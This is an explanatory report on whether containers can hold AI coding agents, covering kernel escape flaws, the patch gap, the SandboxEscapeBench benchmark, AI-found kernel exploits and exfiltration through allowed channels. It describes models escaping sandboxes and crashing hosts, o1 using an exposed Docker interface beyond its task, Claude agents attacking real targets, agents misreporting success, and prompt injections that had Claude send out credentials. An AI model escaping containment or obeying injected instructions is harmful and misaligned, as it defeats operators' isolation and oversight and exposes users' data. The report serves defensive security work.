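### Flaws in code that containers need

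Operators could block much of the code behind the page-cache flaws without breaking their applications, but they could not do this for two other flaws of 2026. One of them, GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), was made public in July and had been in the kernel's futex code for about 15 years. Threads of a program use futexes to wait for one another. Nearly all multi-threaded software needs them, so a system-call filter that blocked them would break most containers. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), an unprivileged user could exploit GhostLock to become root on the host.

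CVE-2026-80521 concerned AF_UNIX sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Docker and Kubernetes allow them by default because much software relies on them. A program can send another program a file handle through such a socket, and the handle can itself refer to a socket. Groups of sockets can end up referring only to each other, so that no program can reach them any more. The kernel therefore has a garbage collector that looks for these groups and frees their memory.

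The flaw was a race condition. When a program sent a handle, the new reference could become visible to the garbage collector slightly before the kernel had queued the message that carried it. If the collector ran in that interval, it could free part of a group but leave a pointer to the freed part in an internal list. Its next run would follow that pointer, causing a use-after-free. The fix, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-80521* (2026), was to remove the entry from the list before freeing the memory.

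Depthfirst, a security company that used an AI model to find the flaw, demonstrated an escape from an unprivileged container to root on the host. The exploit used only permitted system calls, so seccomp didn't block it. Namespaces and control groups didn't prevent the escape either. Red Hat's tests included no flaw of this kind, so their results provide little evidence of whether the same defences would have stopped it.

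The exploit targets Ubuntu 26.04. In *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, Whittaker (2026) points out that such exploits depend on memory layout, build options and changes made by each distribution. An attacker would probably have to adapt it for other systems. The attacker also needs to run code on the machine first, which a coding agent can already do. As of 23 September, there were no confirmed attacks using the flaw.

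### The patch gap

Few servers run the kernel exactly as the Linux project releases it. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian maintain their own versions and backport fixes to them, which means copying the fixes from the project's "upstream" code. An upstream fix is public, so anyone can read it and work out what was wrong, but most servers stay vulnerable until their distribution ships the fix and an administrator installs it, a delay known as the patch gap.

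The gap between the upstream fix and Ubuntu's patches was long for CVE-2026-80521. On 24 July, Depthfirst used a working exploit for the flaw to win a place in kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards kernel exploits. It reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 5 August and learned that a researcher at OpenAI had also found it. The upstream fix landed the next day. Depthfirst published its exploit code on 22 September, 47 days after the fix. Ubuntu still listed its main kernel for version 26.04 as vulnerable, with work in progress, and had shipped no fix for versions 24.04 and 22.04, where the flaw affected at least some kernel packages. Ubuntu had given the flaw medium priority, although its severity score was 7.8 out of 10.

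If the example team's server ran Ubuntu 26.04, the team could have installed every available update and still been vulnerable to a published exploit. The Hacker News found that neither Depthfirst nor Ubuntu had offered a temporary workaround. The team could have applied the upstream patch and built its own kernel or, as Depthfirst recommended, moved the agent off the shared kernel.

It is unclear whether Ubuntu has since closed this gap. By 28 October, OSV's record linked to advisories from Red Hat, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux. Its only Ubuntu entry had the label OSV uses for Ubuntu's vulnerability tracker, and it listed no Ubuntu security notice. That suggests a fix may still have been missing, but a missing database link is weak evidence. Because Ubuntu maintains many kernel variants, an administrator would need to check the tracker for the exact kernel package on the server.

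Some delays have a good reason, because a distribution that rushes a fix for the kernel's AF_UNIX garbage collector could plausibly introduce another flaw. In March 2026, *CVE-2025-13350 for Ubuntu Linux kernel* (Arnold, 2026) disclosed that Canonical had backported a patch incorrectly, mixing parts of an old and a new version of this collector and creating a flaw that existed only in Ubuntu. Backporting had also spread CVE-2026-80521 itself, because the kernel's developers copied the faulty code from version 6.10 into the older 6.1 and 6.6 branches.

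Canonical changed its release process in September 2026 to speed up kernel updates. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026) reports that a new two-week update cycle now starts every week. In the first week, Canonical builds the kernel and checks that it runs. In the second, it tests the kernel on certified hardware. Administrators can install the build after the first week if they accept the risk of a less tested kernel. A fix that just misses the start of one cycle has to wait for the next, so it can take about three weeks to reach ordinary users even without complications. Canonical also aims to publish a workaround within one or two days of a flaw's disclosure, if a safe one exists.

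An early test of the new process was CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in how the kernel accepts TCP connections, with a severity score of 9.8. An attacker exploits it by sending network traffic to the server, so it isn't a container escape in the usual sense. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* dates the upstream fix to 5 October. On 3 November, fixes for Ubuntu's three current long-term releases were still in testing, and *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix* (Sneddon, 2026) suggests that the new process's fixed-length testing period caused the delay. Debian had shipped its fix weeks earlier. Canonical defended the wait in Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*, explaining that it tests on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices. TecAdmin has since listed fixed kernels for Ubuntu as available.

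Ubuntu sometimes releases fixes before a flaw is made public. It released its first fixes for DirtyClone on 2 June, and the company JFrog waited until 25 June to disclose the flaw. This coordination works only if nobody else publishes the details first. Linuxiac notes that an installed fix has no effect until the server reboots into the new kernel. If agents on a shared machine run for days at a time, the operator may be tempted to delay the reboot, which prolongs the patch gap.

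### What the count of kernel flaws measures

Depthfirst argues that containers are no longer a security boundary. Part of its evidence is a count of 5,976 unique kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026, a figure that Cybernews repeats. According to *Слишком много уязвимостей* (2026), a Russian news report, Canonical counted more than 1,500 in September, of which just under half were rated high and about 200 critical. Not every vulnerability in these counts necessarily gives an attacker a way out of a container.

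The kernel project's rules for assigning CVE numbers explain much of the total. In 2024 the project became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may issue numbers for flaws in its own software. It treats nearly any kernel bug that affects a running system as a possible vulnerability and assigns it a number without first requiring proof that an attacker can exploit it. The number of recorded flaws rose noticeably after the change, and AI tools that search for bugs have since pushed it higher.

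Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71079* (2026) describes a deadlock in the kernel's code for near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payments. Two parts of that code could each end up waiting for a lock that the other held, so neither could continue. The description mentions no way to gain privileges, and a typical server has no such radio, but the bug counts the same in the total as CVE-2026-80521.

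Counting only the most severe flaws would not solve the problem. The TCP flaw scores 9.8 because anyone on the network can attempt it. Root.cz's *Kritická chyba ve sledování spojení IPv6 v linuxovém jádře* describes another critical flaw, which scores 9.1 and lets network traffic bypass a firewall. Neither is primarily a way out of a container. CVE-2026-80521 is a way out, but it scores only 7.8, partly because the attacker needs local access, which a coding agent already has.

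Counting the usable escapes would require checking each of the 5,976 flaws against a particular kernel and container configuration. A flaw is usable only if the faulty code is present and reachable, and the error gives the attacker more than a crash. Each condition rules out some flaws, but nobody has published how many would remain. Even a small share would matter, because an attacker needs only one that works. The total is a better measure of how much work distributions have to do. Canonical's notice on Copy Fail, for instance, covers 196 CVEs in one update for one kernel variant.

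Reeves and colleagues focused on the runtime because other researchers had already studied kernel flaws and misconfigurations. Running exploits inside containers tests isolation more directly than counting flaws. In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin and colleagues ran 88 known exploits inside containers with default settings, and 50 of them worked. Many of those did damage only within the container, but 11 broke its isolation and gave the attacker higher privileges. Capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control did more to prevent this than namespaces and control groups, which fits what Rickerd saw eight years later.

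The 11 successes are 12.5% of the exploits tested, but that is not the chance that a given kernel flaw allows an escape. The 2018 study used a selection of existing exploits, and not all of them targeted the kernel. Both the kernel and Docker's default filter have also changed considerably since then. Red Hat's tests are much more recent but cover only two flaws on one platform. A modern equivalent of the 2018 study would run 2026 exploits against several distributions with their default settings and include flaws such as GhostLock that a filter cannot reasonably block.

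## How well AI agents find and use escapes

A way out of a container endangers the host only if the agent inside can use it. The agent's easiest task is to exploit a weakness that somebody has already pointed out. An agent on its own usually has to work out which known weakness is present before exploiting it, and if there is none, it has to discover an unpublished flaw. Researchers have used a controlled benchmark to measure how well models recognise and exploit known weaknesses. The evidence on discovery comes mostly from companies and researchers describing their own finds, and some explain the human contribution much better than others.

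### A benchmark with planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Each of its 18 tasks is a container in which the researchers deliberately left a publicly known weakness. Four tasks concern orchestration with Kubernetes, eight the container's settings or runtime, and six the kernel. The weaknesses include privileged mode, a mounted Docker socket, the runc flaws CVE-2019-5736 and CVE-2024-21626, and the kernel flaws Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe.

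Each container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as its host, so a model that breaks out reaches only the virtual machine and not the researchers' own servers. To pass, the model must submit the exact secret string stored in a file on the virtual machine. This strict test is useful because some models report success when they have failed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run.

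The model gets a command line in the container, usually as root. Its instructions are to escape, and they include the file's location but not the container's weakness. Each model attempts each task five times. In the original test, a run ended after 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes, not access tokens).

A security expert sorted the 18 tasks into five levels of difficulty, from mistakes that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes to flaws that would take one or two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently. One agreed with the first expert on 11 tasks, and the other on 10. Most disagreements were by one level, so the levels are a reasonable but rough guide.

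### What the first models could do

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the nine models in the original test. Both succeeded in every scored run on levels 1 and 2, and each had a success rate of 0.40 on level 3 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.56). Marchand and colleagues write that neither model succeeded on level 4 or 5, but their full results include two successes by Opus 4.5 in five runs of one level-5 task.

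The 0.40 success rate at level 3 is an average over seven tasks with very different results. Each model succeeded in 14 of its 15 runs on the same three tasks and never solved the other four. The outcome depended almost entirely on which weakness was present, so an operator can't use 0.40 as the odds of an escape on a particular server. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this, because it treats the runs as independent.

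Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs overall (11% to 27%), and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16% (9% to 24%). Yet both escaped through the mounted Docker socket every time. Of the 13 models with published results, including those tested later, only GPT-5-nano failed that task, and it succeeded in three of five runs. If the example team mounts the socket, choosing a weaker model will probably not protect the team.

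Many runs cost about one dollar. Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, but a single task may behave quite differently. On some tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model needed to do a minimum amount of work to make progress. Marchand and colleagues therefore caution against treating a failure at a small budget as evidence that a weakness is safe.

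The paper also gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 0.49 and 56%, which measure different things. The results table lists 44 successes, which is 0.49 of the 90 planned runs. (The table itself gives 0.52 because it leaves out six runs without a score.) The paper describes the 56% as a share of runs, but it matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, 10 out of 18.

The researchers repeated the test with hints that named the weakness, to separate the difficulty of recognising it from the difficulty of exploiting it. Below about 100,000 tokens, hints greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which suggests that early in a run the main difficulty is working out what is wrong with the container. With more tokens, hints still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. GPT-5's remaining failures may have come more from trouble exploiting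 the weakness, although the researchers suspect that the hint also narrowed its search too early.

Models also recognised weaknesses that nobody had planted. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended ways to reach the file, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. AISI takes this as a sign, in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, that gaps appear easily even when security-conscious people design the setup. It adds that every successful breakout in the first round of results used a previously disclosed vulnerability.

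### Mythos Preview and the limits of the benchmark

Soon after publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five runs and succeeded in 76 of 90 runs overall.

| Level (tasks) | GPT-5, 2.5 million tokens | Opus 4.5, 2.5 million tokens | GPT-5.5, 100 million tokens | Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens |
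|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) |
| 2 (3) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) | 1.00 (0.77–1.00) | 0.87 (0.62–0.96) | 1.00 (0.80–1.00) |
| 3 (7) | 0.41 (0.26–0.58) | 0.41 (0.26–0.58) | 0.66 (0.49–0.79) | 0.86 (0.71–0.94) |
| 4 (2) | 0.00 (0.00–0.28) | 0.00 (0.00–0.32) | 0.00 (0.00–0.28) | 0.30 (0.11–0.60) |
| 5 (3) | 0.00 (0.00–0.20) | 0.14 (0.04–0.40) | 0.47 (0.25–0.70) | 0.87 (0.62–0.96) |

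These rates exclude runs without a score, which is why the older models have 0.41 on level 3 instead of 0.40. The newer models had far more tokens, so the table probably overstates how much the models themselves improved.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, its own exploit attempts crashed the sandbox. This happened in seven of its ten runs on level 4, which may explain why it did worse there than on level 5. The sandbox also crashed in 47% to 65% of the other new models' failed runs. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at large budgets, but the many crashes make it hard to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

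Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. But in 18 of the 75 crashes they identified, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after a kernel exploit. On the example team's server, a crash like that would take down every other team's containers even though the agent had not escaped.

No scores on the public tasks seem to have been published for models released since, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. New scores would add little now that one model has solved every task. AISI keeps a private test set, which may still distinguish between newer models.

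In a real deployment, an agent escapes only if the container has a weakness it can reach, it tries to use that weakness, and nobody stops it in time. SandboxEscapeBench plants the weakness, instructs the model to escape, and has no active monitoring. Its success rates therefore don't measure the odds of escape from a defended deployment, as Marchand and colleagues acknowledge. The planted software flaws all date from 2024 or earlier, so a server with current updates should have none of them, but it could still have the insecure settings that models exploited most reliably.

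The benchmark may also understate what an agent could do. The models had no web-search tool and ran in a simple loop, and the researchers think the models could do better with more sophisticated agent software.

### Discovering new flaws

If the example team has chosen sound settings and installed every update, its agent can escape only through a new flaw or one the team has no fix for. AI models could already help to find kernel flaws in 2025. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how Heelan found one in the kernel's file-sharing server with OpenAI's o3 model. He used no agent software or tools, but he was an expert already auditing that code, so he had chosen where the model looked.

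Accounts from 2026 differ widely on how much of the work AI did. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher describes using AI to find a flaw in the kernel's packet scheduler, demonstrate it and improve the exploit for a hacking competition. The researcher found that AI helped speed up the work but was "still lacking in reasoning ability", and considered human judgement crucial, especially in the fine-tuning. At the security company XBOW, an AI system did most of the work on CVE-2026-72018, from deciding what to examine to developing the exploit. Cybernews reports that human reviewers had thought the error too weak to matter.

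*AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) credits VEGA, an AI platform built by Nebula Security, with finding GhostLock, the futex flaw. As with Depthfirst's CVE-2026-80521, the credit alone doesn't show how much people contributed by choosing the target, discarding false leads or repairing the exploit.

iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* covers a flaw in the host's kernel that allowed an escape from a microVM. Paulos Yibelo's team at pwn.ai led the research and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine. The model's tokens cost less than $700, a figure that leaves out the researchers' time.

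Some flaws that AI agents find matter less than they first appear to. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable kernel flaws, a kind he had never found before. Red Hat assessed five potential issues from that work and stressed that it is hard to separate flaws that affect real systems from noise. Still, bugs found by AI systems have raised the number of kernel vulnerabilities per release from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026).

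The largest effort so far is OpenAI's. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the company ran a group of agents on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. The agents first selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, roughly 3 million lines or about 7% of the total. Within 12 hours they reported 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these in isolated virtual machines, then wrote 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, using 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploited flaw.

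Agents did most of this work, but people reviewed every exploit and patch before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's maintainers. The agents' reports were not always accurate. In an earlier run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 had reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. That is an error in a vulnerability report, but the other flaw would be just as useful to an attacker.

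OpenAI's 948 exploits worked from an ordinary user's account on a standard desktop system. A container's restrictions would stop some of them, and OpenAI has not said how many would work from a default Docker container. Even if only one in a hundred did, that would be about nine escapes from an up-to-date server.

An agent working secretly from inside a container would also have a harder time than OpenAI's pipeline did. OpenAI's agents could crash test machines freely, whereas a failed kernel exploit might crash the example team's server and alert the administrators. The agent might need a lot of model time, and its operator could notice the bill. But it wouldn't have to find hundreds of flaws, and it wouldn't have to find a new one if it could use a published flaw during the patch gap. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day project, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 of the flaws upstream, and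 299 were under public discussion.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, in which a researcher at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine on his computer. The model first escaped using recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After he installed all updates, it used published flaws whose fixes had not yet reached the software packages or that nobody had classified as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model found several new flaws and escaped again. Between his updates, the model worked by itself for hours at a time. The experiment used only one machine, but the virtual machine's boundary was stronger than a container's.

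### Ability and inclination

A model that can escape a sandbox may not try to unless told to. SandboxEscapeBench cannot measure whether a model would try on its own, because it instructs every model to escape. Unwillingness to follow that instruction can still lower a model's score, which makes the benchmark a less exact measure of ability.

GPT-5.2 had an overall success rate of 0.27 (0.19 to 0.37), compared with 0.50 (0.40 to 0.60) for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But some of the gap may reflect willingness instead of skill. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped working before its tokens ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

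An operator shouldn't count on such refusals. Models often refused at one point in a run and then carried on, sometimes solving the task. Many refusals were conditional, with the model asking for proof of authorisation. An attacker who controls the text the agent reads could try to supply that proof.

Researchers can study inclination more directly by testing whether agents carry out harmful tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises *RedCode*, which tested 19 language models on more than 4,000 cases. The models rejected risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs, so a coding agent may refuse an obvious escape attempt but still run a test file whose danger is harder to spot.

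Agents can also cross a boundary simply because it blocks their task. Marchand and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, o1 found an exposed Docker interface on the evaluation's host and used it to read protected files.

InfoQ (2026) reports three incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models on hacking exercises reached the public internet and compromised real targets. Their instructions said they were in an offline simulation, but the network settings had left internet access open. The models did not escape to the host, and they apparently did not know that their targets were real.

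OpenAI's agents have also exploited a known kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, outside a benchmark. SecurityWeek found no other reports of real attacks using it, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

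## What a compromised agent can damage with and without an escape

An agent can do serious harm without leaving its container, because it can misuse everything its operator gave it. In the running example, that means a repository, an access token and network access to two outside services. If the agent escapes, it can also damage the server and the other teams' containers. The container protects the team only against this additional damage, so its value depends on how much of the possible damage lies outside it.

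### Blast radius, probability and loss

To estimate its agent's blast radius, the example team would list everything the agent could read, change or trigger, trace what further access each item gives, and estimate the damage from the worst use of each. The result depends on the agent's access and the value of what it can reach. The blast radius grows as soon as the team extends the token to a second repository, even if nobody ever attacks the agent. It shrinks if the team starts keeping backups elsewhere, because deleting the repository would then do less damage.

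The probability of compromise is separate from the damage a compromised agent can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its engineers' account of what has worked and failed in containing their own agents, also separates the two. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. The possible damage has grown, though, because the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

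Many safeguards affect only the probability that a harmful command runs. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic has since added a mode in which a classifier approves commands instead, which misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Better prompts or a better classifier would stop more harmful commands, but any that got through could do as much damage as before.

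The actual loss is usually smaller than the blast radius, because the attacker may want only one key or an administrator may stop the agent halfway. But isolation can make it harder to notice an attack in time to stop it. Companies that considered Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, found that their intrusion-detection software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork runs code. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

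### What the example agent can harm from inside

The table compares what the example agent can reach inside the container with what it can reach after an escape that gives it root on the server. An escape that gives it fewer privileges than root would add less access.

| | Without an escape | With root on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The repository and any secrets in it | Every team's files |
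| Credentials | One access token | The server's credentials and the other containers' tokens |
| Network | The code-hosting service and the package server | Whatever the server can reach |
| Programs | Those in its own container | All containers and the administrators' processes |
| People outside the team | Anyone who runs the team's code | Anyone who runs any team's code |

The agent can read and change everything in the repository. If compromised, it could copy the source code and any passwords developers left in it, or add a flaw subtle enough to pass review. Some files in the repository also control other programs. For example, build scripts do this when a developer runs them on the server.

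Settings files can be just as dangerous, and developers may not think of them as code. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anyone who could write to the repository could therefore have a command run on the computer of the next person to open it. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in code that ran before the user had agreed to anything, and fixed them by postponing this step until after the trust prompt. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists a similar flaw, since patched, that could leak a user's Anthropic API keys. (An API key is a credential that a program uses to call an online service.)

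A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, also involved repository settings. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of the product's published flaws, identifies it as CVE-2026-121614. Git can run an external program named in a repository's settings. If an agent changed those settings in a mounted repository, certain Docker commands that the user ran later would start the agent's chosen program on the host with the user's permissions. The agent would escape by editing only a file that it had permission to edit. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.50.0.

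Injected instructions can also outlast the session. Coding agents keep notes and standing instructions in files, often in the project folder, and load them each time they start. Anthropic expects attackers to target these files. If the example agent wrote an attacker's instructions into one of them, replacing the container would not help, because the next agent would load the same file.

The token's permissions determine how far the damage spreads beyond the repository. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* describes an attack from August 2025 in which malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, used the coding agents already on developers' machines to search for secrets. The attackers also stole GitHub tokens and used them to make the victims' private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on those machines. GitGuardian, a company that tracks leaked credentials,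 counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 compromised repositories. The attack didn't involve containers, but a container around the agent wouldn't have stopped the attackers from making the repositories public with stolen tokens, since that step took place entirely at GitHub.

Attackers may use a leaked token before anyone revokes it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Bots also tested the OpenAI keys, but left them alone for weeks before emptying an account in under a day, so a week without misuse is weak evidence that a leaked key is safe.

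The experiment also supports giving an agent narrow permissions. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round were restricted, and bots made no calls with the restricted ones that used model time. The researchers conclude that the bots can tell restricted keys from open ones. A restricted key can still do harm if an attacker wants what it permits. For the example team, a token that can push to one branch of one repository would be much safer than one with a developer's full rights.

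The last group at risk is everyone who later runs what the agent produced. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that on 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. With either version installed, starting Python was enough to run code that stole cloud and GitHub credentials. The package repository removed both versions in under an hour. The package has nearly 200,000 downloads a month, so at the average rate there would have been fewer than 300 in that time. But Microsoft told everyone affected to rebuild their development environment and replace every credential accessible from it, and two weeks later the project's source repository was still closed.

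ETN doesn't link that attack to an AI agent, but an agent that can push code could do the same kind of harm if the team releases a harmful change without catching it. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for the university's developers, warns that isolating an agent from the host doesn't show that its code is safe to ship, and tells developers to keep reviewing the agent's changes before merging them.

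Outsiders can also suffer directly, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, so an estimate of the blast radius has to include systems that the operator doesn't own.

### Channels that nobody meant to provide

The team could try to stop leaks by closing every route out of the container except the ones the agent needs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, explained why this is difficult. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. An operating system can keep the service from opening the customer's other files, but the service needs some of the data to do its job and may pass that data to the service's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. In the running example, the team is the customer, the agent is the service and an attacker takes the owner's place.

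Lampson pointed out that a service that does its work badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no sign. Anthropic has the same difficulty with agents, because when injected instructions make an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" sorts the ways a service can leak data into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are ones the service uses as part of its work, such as the bill it sends, because the amount charged can encode a small message. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, the service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can read the message from changes in its own speed.

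The code the example agent pushes is a legitimate channel that the team cannot close. The agent can hide information in that code for anyone who can read the repository. The agent also shares a processor with the other containers, which may still detect when it is busy even though control groups cap its processor use.

Shared disks can provide storage channels. The Hacker News (2026) reported in September that a customer of Cloudflare's container service could read data that other customers' containers had left on the same server. The flaw also affected a version of the service that Cloudflare sells for running code written by AI agents. It would be a poor way to receive a message, because an attacker couldn't choose whose data to read, but it could expose customers' data without their sending anything. Cloudflare has fixed the flaw.

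Network restrictions can leave similar gaps. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes one in Docker Sandboxes, where Docker applied the allowlist of permitted destinations to web traffic but not to name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address. According to the advisory text on stack.watch, a program could send data to an attacker's domain by hiding it in the names it looked up. A second flaw let diagnostic network messages through after Docker's daemon restarted. The advisories call both flaws covert channels, although name lookups better fit Lampson's definition of a legitimate channel, since their purpose is to send a name to a server.

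The simplest remedy Lampson considered was total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. It would also make a coding agent nearly useless. A second remedy, masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. The example team could do this for its package server by fixing the list of packages beforehand, so that the agent can't choose what its download requests reveal. The team can't do this for the finished code, because writing that code is the agent's job.

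An easier option is for the team to accept some leakage and limit its rate. At one bit per second, copying a 100-megabyte repository through an unintended channel would take about 25 years, but copying a 40-character key would take little more than five minutes. A rate limit can therefore protect large amounts of data but barely protects credentials. The team also can limit only the channels it knows about, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

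### Two leaks that needed no escape

Anthropic's most instructive failures involved routes its engineers had deliberately left open. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The machine can access only the folder the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Its network rules have to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without those servers.

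Someone outside the company reported a way to steal files through that traffic. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder. It then used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file-storage service, which placed them in the attacker's account. The proxy, which inspects outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

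Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but elsewhere in the same account says that its custom proxy was the part that failed. Both descriptions are reasonable because the proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the destination, not what the agent could do there. Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at that address.

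The example team's rules have the same weakness if its code-hosting service lets anyone open an account. An attacker could include a token for their own account in the injected instructions, and the agent could use it to push the team's private code there. The push would go to an approved address and would not use the team's own token. To prevent this, the team would need a proxy that checks whose credential each request carries and, ideally, which operation it requests.

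Anthropic fixed Cowork this way, with a new proxy that rejects any request to the company's servers that doesn't carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

Docker Sandboxes had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-105452, which stack.watch dates to October 2026. Docker's proxy added the user's credential to outgoing requests but could pass along a second credential supplied by the program inside the sandbox. Some services would then accept the request as coming from the attacker's account, exposing the data in the request.

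The second leak came from an exercise in February 2026, in which an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The message looked like a normal request to run something for a co-worker. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

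All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often such tricks succeed in general. It does show how much the chance of compromise depends on the route of attack. On a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. Defences against prompt injection look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. In these runs the instruction came from the user, so there was no conflict to detect.

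Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this leak, through network rules that block the unknown address or file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. The example team's container has both protections, so its agent has no cloud credentials to read and cannot contact an address the attacker chooses. But the agent has a token, and an attacker who knew the team's network rules could ask it to send that token through the code-hosting service.

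### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

Anthropic also argues that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whatever the cause of the compromise. Docker Sandboxes follows this principle. The developer stores a key on the host, and the agent sends its requests with a placeholder. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key, so the agent can use the key without seeing it.

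Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, describes a way to steal the key anyway. Docker lets developers install "kits", which are packaged agent configurations, often written by other people. A kit names the services whose keys it needs and the addresses where the proxy should send them. The developer has to approve this the first time, but Kennedy found that a later update to an approved kit could make the proxy send the real key to an attacker's server without new approval.

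The cause was a missing check. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that Docker recorded the addresses the developer had approved but never consulted that list again. When a request came in, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved some use of the service by a kit. It then sent the key to whatever address the kit's current version specified. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

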